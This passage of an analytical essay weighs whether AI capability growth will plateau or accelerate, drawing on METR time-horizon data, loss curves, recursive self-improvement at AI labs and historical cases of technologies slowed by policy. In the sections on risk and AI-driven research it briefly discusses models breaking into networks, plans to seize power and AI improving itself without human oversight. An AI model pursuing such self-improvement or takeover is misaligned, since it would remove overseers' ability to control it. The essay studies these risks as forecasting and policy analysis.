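The Opus 4.5 reading was public seven weeks before the paper appeared, but its interval was too wide to refute the curve on its own. The other two readings come from METR's newer tasks, which produce higher readings for recent models than the older tasks did. The largest rise METR reported among those models was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by 55% brings it to about 5.2 hours, just under the lower bound of Opus 4.6's interval and well under that of Mythos Preview's.

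In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra gives evidence that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. METR's tasks included 19 that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. So AI progress did not start levelling off in June 2025 towards a ceiling of three-hour or even five-hour tasks.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

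Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting because it offers a reason for growth to stop. The paper treats the reasoning that models have done since late 2024 as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model, or base model, can do:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own sigmoid, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and reasoning ability counts as zero for models that don't use reasoning. When the researchers fitted this model to METR's data, the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability. On this account, progress came from bigger models and more data until they became too expensive, and then from reasoning, which will also level off. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

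They support the idea with a theorem about k technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a distance α apart. Total capability is the product

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where x is time and σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Before x = 0, the product grows like e^(kx). After the last inflection point, it is already at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple. In between it is roughly

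exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

The researchers describe this middle stretch as exponential growth that continues, at a shrinking rate, until the last technology levels off.

When several quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Each technology in the theorem contributes a growth rate of about 1 while it is young and about 0 once it has matured, so the total growth rate is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet levelled off. If capability doubles every four months with three young technologies, it doubles every six months with two and every 12 months with one. Growth from a fixed set of equally powerful technologies therefore slows as they mature. METR's measured doubling time instead fell, from 196 days over the whole period to 89 days since 2024. For the theorem to fit that record, new technologies must have arrived faster than old ones levelled off, or the newer ones must have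 been more powerful.

METR's older tasks can't show whether growth flattened in July 2026, because by May the best models were too capable for those tasks to measure. Other evidence suggests it did not. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of research at Anthropic, which found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. The assessment covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted parts of it.

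Later results also count against the paper's claim about base models. OpenAI's figures show pretraining loss continuing to improve from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and later models. Raschka (2026) comments in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining never stopped improving but was "boring", so most of the attention went to reinforcement learning.

Gains from reasoning may still slow. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. Progress would then return to a slower rate, but this alone would not cause a plateau.

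### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

METR answers the S-curve objection by pointing out that small differences in the early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. For example, if progress is logistic and the best model has a 10-hour horizon, the ceiling is 1,000 hours if that horizon is 1% below the exponential trend, 100 hours if it is 10% below, and 50 hours if it is 20% below. METR cannot measure any recent model's horizon to within 20%.

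The same reasoning limits what METR can conclude. METR calls a logistic curve "a poor fit" because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so it must fit early data about as well as an exponential does. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is more careful and says it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR's data are good evidence against a ceiling of three hours but almost no evidence for or against a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

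A bend in the chart could also come from the tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold rises.

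Horizon growth sped up after models passed the range where gains came easily, although it should have slowed even if their underlying ability kept improving at the same rate. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to an hour, doubling about every 5.6 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it rose to more than five hours, doubling about every 3.7 months. Underlying ability may therefore have accelerated more than METR's chart suggests.

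Without a theory of what drives a trend, a forecaster can fall back on its age. Astral Codex Ten proposes *Lindy's Law*, which says that a process of unknown workings will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Under the simplest version, a trend that is A years old has a chance of

t / (A + t)

of ending within the next t years. The post dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old, and gets a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

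That figure depends on the starting date. If Ge and colleagues are right that progress comes from a series of separate technologies, the relevant age may be that of the latest one. Reasoning models were about two years old in late 2026, so the rule gives roughly a 50% chance that progress from them will end within another two years. The rule also leaves out what people know about AI, such as the likely limits on compute.

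### Earlier predictions of a wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that larger neural networks would remain unreliable and that AI needed to combine them with older methods based on explicit symbols and rules. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the following March. The title was wrong as a forecast of progress, but the complaint about reliability has held up better. In METR's 2025 data, the tasks a model could complete with 80% reliability took people about a fifth as long as those it could complete with 50% reliability.

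The next prominent claim of a plateau came in November 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He was looking for something else to scale, and did not expect AI as a whole to stop improving. On Epoch AI's index, models without reasoning had been gaining only about 6 points a year, but reasoning models then gained 14. Developers had already found that they could scale reasoning by the time newspapers were reporting the plateau.

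Both episodes fit the view that AI progress depends on a series of inventions. In 2024 the next invention arrived in time, but the one after it might not, and METR's trend line doesn't show where it would come from.

People who extended the trend have recently guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40. The estimate for Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, and Planned Obsolescence records a new guess of more than 100 hours.

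Astral Codex Ten adds examples of failed plateau predictions from other fields. Forecasters repeatedly expected solar power's growth to level off, and the United Nations kept predicting that the fall in birth rates would slow. These examples are good warnings against predicting a plateau just because a trend looks extreme, but they are a hand-picked list of failures. Someone who predicted in 1980 that the airspeed record would stand for decades, for example, would have been right.

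### Where today's sceptics expect progress to stall

Few current sceptics think AI has stopped improving. Naam calls AI's real-world capabilities impressive but objects to forecasts that far exceed them. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, implies task horizons at 80% reliability that are 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 114 times as long as Google's.

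In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These sceptics have a plausible explanation for why progress might plateau, which is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and people may never agree on whether an essay is good. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work was needed to understand this.

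Progress could therefore level off in work that depends on judgement while it continues in work that a program can check. But a plateau is a claim about how fast models are improving, and most of the evidence so far concerns how good they are at judgement-based work. Hong's result would look the same whether models have stalled below the bar or will clear it next year. METR's grades for AI-designed evaluations were also low but had risen over the previous year. Naam's comparison from June to October 2026 does concern speed, and it shows that growth was slower than forecast but had not stopped.

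A plateau of this kind would protect against some risks more than others. It is easy to check whether an attacker has broken into a computer, so developers could keep training models to get better at it. A plan to seize power would probably depend more on judging people and institutions, where the sceptics expect models to remain weak.

### What a plateau would do to the risk

A plateau would prevent the worst dangers that Amodei describes only if capability levelled off below the point where AI could help build a biological weapon or take over large computer networks. If it levelled off even slightly above that point, the dangerous models would exist and would stay dangerous.

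The cumulative chance of a catastrophe would also keep rising after a plateau. A constant hazard of 1% a month gives a 45% chance of catastrophe within five years and 70% within ten. In Gan's terms, a plateau ends the step hazard, which comes from moving to stronger models, but not the state hazard, which comes from living with the existing ones.

Hazard could rise even if capability plateaued, because more people would gain access to the models. Rivals catch up, prices fall, and developers cannot take back model weights they have released for anyone to download. Suppose everyone who runs a dangerous model without safeguards adds the same small hazard. If the number of these people doubled every year, a hazard of 1% a month would reach 8% a month after three years.

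Safeguards would last longer, however, because capability would no longer outgrow them. Laws would also go out of date more slowly, since a rule that took two years to pass would still fit the models it was written for. Political attention would probably do more good after a plateau than while capability is growing quickly.

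## The objection that progress comes in jumps or speeds up

If AI progress levels off, the danger will probably fall short of the forecasts. But it could exceed them if capability jumps or speeds up instead of growing steadily as the trend lines show. Amodei himself expects the curve to bend upwards.

A *jump in level* is a one-off gain, after which growth continues at the old rate, whereas a *change of rate* alters growth in every later year. The two are hard to tell apart for some months, since either would put the newest models above the old trend line. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some way at a certain score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), and the index rises by 14 points a year, as it has since late 2024. The table gives the time until AI reaches that score.

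| Distance to the dangerous score | No change | Index jumps 7 points today | Growth rate doubles today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 28 points | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 56 points | 48 months | 42 months | 24 months |

The jump brings the date forward by six months however distant the score is, while the faster rate halves the wait.

A smooth average can also hide sudden gains in individual abilities. A forecaster may predict the index correctly and still not foresee that the next model will be able to break into banks.

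### Sudden abilities under a smooth average

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities* of language models, meaning abilities that smaller models lacked, that larger ones had, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic, but scores rose sharply from that size up.

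A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly only because of how the tests were scored. Most of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. That is 0.6% when p is 60%, 11% when p is 80%, and 60% when p is 95%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the Stanford researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the scores rose gradually.

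This explanation accounts for many of the steep curves, but sometimes the all-or-nothing score is what matters. For example, an attacker who needs ten steps to get into a network gains little from completing nine.

Later work also found thresholds that the scoring does not explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value. This held even with a score that gives partial credit.

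OpenAI's loss figures provide a recent example. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) says the company puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91 and reports that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would therefore not have predicted the mathematical results.

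### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

Researchers testing whether the overall rate has changed must avoid favoring curves merely for being flexible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this by testing predictions. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola (the fastest), to the models available up to a certain date. It compared each curve's predictions with later models, chiefly those of the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

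Epoch AI tested this on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply, so these models brought both a jump in capability and faster progress.

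Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The test therefore doesn't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up, and forecasts for 2028 depend heavily on which it is. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have drawn the second line. The first reasoning models came out that September.

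WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, so they may gain less on this test from the reinforcement learning that developers have concentrated on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change reliably. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Because they measure much the same kind of work, their agreement is little evidence of faster progress elsewhere.

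The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% rise in the ECI's growth rate to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and a 40% rise in the time horizon's growth rate to October. With so few record-setting models, a fitted break can easily be several months off.

Bigger investments did not reliably produce big jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that much larger training runs might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Progress on METR's tasks turned out to be perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jump, even though several developers had by then trained models with far more compute than GPT-4.

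### Anthropic's models since October 2025

In the spring of 2026 some observers suspected a second speed-up. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four possible explanations: the result was a fluke, Anthropic had made an unusually large training run that it could not soon repeat, models were learning general skills that make long tasks easier, or AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Todd favoured the fluke and the large training run, noting that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and so was probably a much larger model.

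METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, then worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks up to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. The main result, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

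That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would mean that part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

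Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers, which is plausible. METR took no payment for the work and could publish its main conclusions freely, so its judgement deserves some trust even without the evidence. But METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot choose between them without seeing it.

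Anthropic's public models alone could reasonably be read as showing a jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out because they continue to rise too steeply. But there could have been both a jump and a faster rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the later models then fit a slope about 1.6 times the earlier one. On that reading, part of the year's nearly doubled progress was a single gain that may not recur.

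The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, gives a less dramatic explanation, in which the field's acceleration in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models and then led the field. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor of two, but not until late 2025. Both companies may therefore have had the same speed-up at different times, caused by large-scale training of models to reason. If so, the leading edge of AI as a whole has sped up once rather than twice.

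Catching up fits the public ECI, which shows no new break in 2026, and requires no new cause. METR's non-public evidence may count against this explanation, but the public evidence suggests it accounts for Anthropic's record about as well as AI-driven research does.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The steepest recent change is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Raschka explains that researchers calculate this loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, or piece of text, that actually came next, and averaging the results. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%, and 0.69 would correspond to 50%.

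These small gains multiply over a passage. When loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token, a correct 100-token passage of code becomes e^15, or about three million, times as probable.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses. The lines meet in February 2026, when the yearly fall in loss increases sevenfold, from 0.022 to 0.156. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier pace and between five and six months at the later one.

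The factor of seven is rather uncertain. METR gives a range of about four to ten depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI and reviewed by a person. OpenAI admits that the code sample is small. It also changed its *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the old trend may look flatter than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and a change of tokenizer in 2024 could not by itself have produced a steep fall two years later.

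A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and the improvement began with GPT-5.3. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model called Spud as the result of two years of research, and it dates from about March 2026, close to the bend. gw does not insist that the catch-up explanation is correct, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat".

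Anthropic's figures lend it some support. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December, and METR judged that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A company with no backlog would show a milder bend in its loss curve. The two companies measured loss on different texts, though, so nobody can compare the curves directly.

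From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or roughly 0.04 a year. If the catching-up account is right and OpenAI was only working through a backlog, the fall should slow towards something like that average during 2027. If AI is finding better training methods by itself, the fall should stay near 0.156 a year or get steeper. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, much like the recent one in mathematics.

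It is odd that two broad capability measures, the ECI and METR's own capability index, did not change trend when the loss bent so sharply. In a note on 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, as when they reason through a problem before answering. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on lower loss and how much on better use of long outputs.

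*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Those 22 points equal more than a year and a half of progress at the current rate, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI may thus have made fast progress first in reasoning and then in pretraining, while the index rose fairly steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If it is correct, the smooth trend on the index would be the sum of quite uneven advances that happened to follow one another.

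### AI research done by AI

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, so better AI speeds up the arrival of still better AI. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of effective compute takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months, so some other limit would have to stop the process. If each takes a quarter longer than the one before, progress slows even though AI does a growing share of the research.

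METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. With progress at 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. dprkay notes that METR's report quotes 11 researchers and that two of them brought up hiring, which one considered the main cause.

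Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers would need for AI to double the overall pace:

1. Progress in effective compute comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. Doubling the total to four while compute still contributes one requires three units from algorithms, so algorithms must improve three times as fast. On other reasonable assumptions the factor is nearer 2.5.
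2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, the boost to labour has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

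Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold boost, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Todd points out, METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, and the people who answer such surveys tend to use AI the most. In the spring, when Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold boost from Mythos, Greenblatt put the actual boost at about 1.6-fold.

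The second step is the most doubtful. If experiments matter more than labour, so that the rate of discovery grows only with the cube root of labour, tripling that rate would take 27 times the labour. Few people would believe that AI already provides that much, so the better conclusion would be that something besides AI caused much of the acceleration.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better AI. METR's findings suggest that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. They are less informative about whether extra labour helps when compute for experiments is scarce. The pace of progress at Anthropic doubled while compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that extra labour hardly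 helps. A shortage of compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that a runaway acceleration has become more likely but that it "could still go either way".

Google DeepMind's evidence is also mixed. In October the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. It attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

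Both statements could be true if AI did much of the work but only kept progress from slowing as ideas became harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have been speaking loosely about products he wants to sell. The October report is backed by numbers, so it deserves more weight, at least for the period it covers.

The evidence for a speed-up around 2024 is good. The evidence for another in 2026 is strong for Anthropic and for OpenAI's pretraining, but weak for the field as a whole. AI probably now contributes noticeably to its own development, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the recent acceleration would have happened without it.

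### What a change of rate does to the schedule

A smooth trend helps legislators predict when AI will reach a dangerous score. If that score is 28 index points away and the index rises by 14 a year, a law that is started now and takes two years to pass will arrive just in time. But if the growth rate doubles after six months, AI will reach the dangerous score nine months later, and the law will pass nine months too late. If legislators wait until the acceleration is obvious, and that takes another six months, the law will be 21 months late.

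The people who study the trend most closely have not foreseen its changes. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. After METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic was five months ahead of its *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the most bullish of these forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. They may have overreacted to one partly redacted report, but a forecast that moves by more than a year in a week is a poor basis for deciding when to pass a law.

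A change of rate is also hard to recognise while it is happening. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, reading METR's report the same week, thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that even the mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. That assessment appeared almost four months later, and a government that waited for visible harm would have learned of the change later still.

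Lorica suggests watching two things at least as closely as models' performance: how much of the work of developing models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Both could give earlier warning than benchmark scores, since a company hands research over to AI before the resulting models appear, but they are harder for outsiders to observe.

The possibility of sudden acceleration strengthens the modest reading of Amodei's remark. Danger may rise quickly in a year when politicians are thinking about something else, and one quiet period gives them no reason to expect another. This possibility gives much less support to the strong reading. If growth sped up because companies had AI do more of their research, the pace depends partly on a decision that identifiable people made and could make differently. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment,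 "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which presumes that avoiding it is possible. Legislators could also restrict how much research AI does, as some proposals would. But a company may find it hard to stop handing research to AI while its rivals are all doing the same.

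## Whether policy changes the pace of capability growth

If each AI company hands research to AI because its rivals do, governments might seem to have little influence over how fast capability grows. This premise of the strong argument is a form of *technological determinism*, the old idea that technology follows its own path and that societies adapt to it more than they steer it.

### Technological determinism

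In his 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technologies arrive in a more or less fixed order because each one needs the knowledge and skills that came before it. The steam mill followed the hand mill, he wrote, because technical progress has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery independently, few inventions come long before their time, and experts can foresee many of them. AI fits this description fairly well, since Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had their own reasoning models within about four months of OpenAI's first.

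Even if technologies arrive in a fixed order, their pace may vary. Heilbroner also thought that determinism described a particular period of history, when societies had freed technical change but had barely begun to build institutions to control it. On that view, determinism would become less true as those institutions improved.

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that any one society can refuse a powerful technology, but societies that refuse tend either to lose wars and markets to those that accept or to change their minds. In the long run, the world therefore ends up with the technologies that give their owners power. For example, Japan's rulers kept most foreigners out for two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades, the country had railways and a modern army.

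Dafoe's mechanism applies best to long periods and the world as a whole, and much less to what one government can do in five years. A ten-year delay would hardly show in a history of technology, but ten more years to prepare for powerful AI could greatly affect how dangerous it is.

Some trends that look like laws of nature continue partly because people plan for them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later revised to every two years. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that Moore's law was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because each firm expected its rivals to keep to the schedule and invested enough to keep up. From the early 1990s the American chip industry published a roadmap of what each generation of chips would need and when, so that suppliers could have their machines ready.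 Chipmakers had also founded a research consortium, Sematech, in 1987, and the US government paid half its budget, about $100 million a year.

Moore's law shows that decades of smooth growth can depend on shared expectations and public money, but coordination couldn't produce whatever rate of progress chipmakers wanted. The doubling of transistor counts slowed in the 2010s because the engineering had become too hard and expensive. AI companies also have shared expectations. They use scaling laws to plan their spending and expect their rivals to do the same, so the smooth growth in training compute may partly reflect their beliefs about one another.

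### Technologies that people slowed down

Nuclear power shows how much policy can change the pace of a technology that already works. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s, but after 1978 they ordered none for about 30 years and cancelled more than 100 earlier orders. Policy explains only part of this decline. Orders were already falling before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 because demand for electricity had slowed and costs had risen. Stricter rules and public opposition then raised costs further. France, meanwhile, launched a state building programme and by 1990 was getting about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

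These countries had access to much the same technology, so the differences came largely from their politics and institutions. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has roughly halved since the mid-1990s, even though people still know how to build reactors and China is now building many of them.

The development of human cloning has stopped almost completely. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a child. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys with a similar method, so cloning a person may well be feasible, but nobody has credibly reported doing it. A country that forgoes human cloning gives up no military strength and few exports, so Dafoe's mechanism gives no reason to expect cloning to spread.

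The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for AI. The United States gave up its own programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its work through a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, and Soviet leaders apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

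A frontier training run is harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory because it needs a very large number of chips and a lot of electricity, though research on algorithms is much easier to hide. An AI treaty could therefore be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention, but only if governments set up verification before they need it.

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it without much thought, even though societies often hold back technologies. One of her many examples is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

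Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race at all. If winning would probably kill the winner, no country has an interest in racing, and one that understands this has a selfish reason to stop. In this argument, policy attention matters a great deal because it can change what governments believe they would gain by winning.

Critics answer that the technologies in her examples offered no strong competitive advantage. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who think the future of AI is already determined, say this of most cases of restraint. Lacking a strep vaccine, for example, did not put any army at a disadvantage. Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argues instead that a pause would move research to less careful countries, deprive safety researchers of new models to study, and end with a sudden jump in capabilities as companies used the chips they had accumulated.

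Grace's cases show that societies don't always develop valuable technologies as fast as they can. They are much weaker evidence that rivals will hold back when each expects a large military advantage. Slowing AI for several years has better precedents than stopping it permanently.

### The case that AI's pace ignores policy

Capability kept growing after a new American administration took office and reversed the government's rhetoric on AI, but neither that administration nor the previous one had tried to limit the growth. Biden's executive order only required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations.

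Better evidence is how close the competitors are. If a law stopped one company, another would soon reach the same point. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

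The followers' small lag is weaker evidence than it looks, because they partly depend on the leaders and would slow down if the leaders did. They can use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and they can copy published or stolen methods. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Those figures imply that, with nobody to copy, Chinese companies would advance at only a third to two-thirds of their present speed.

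### Chip controls and other policies that change the pace

The largest deliberate attempt by one government to slow AI began in October 2022, when the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia designed the H800, which had slower links between chips, to fall just within the limits, and the United States banned it a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In December 2025 Trump loosened the controls, agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

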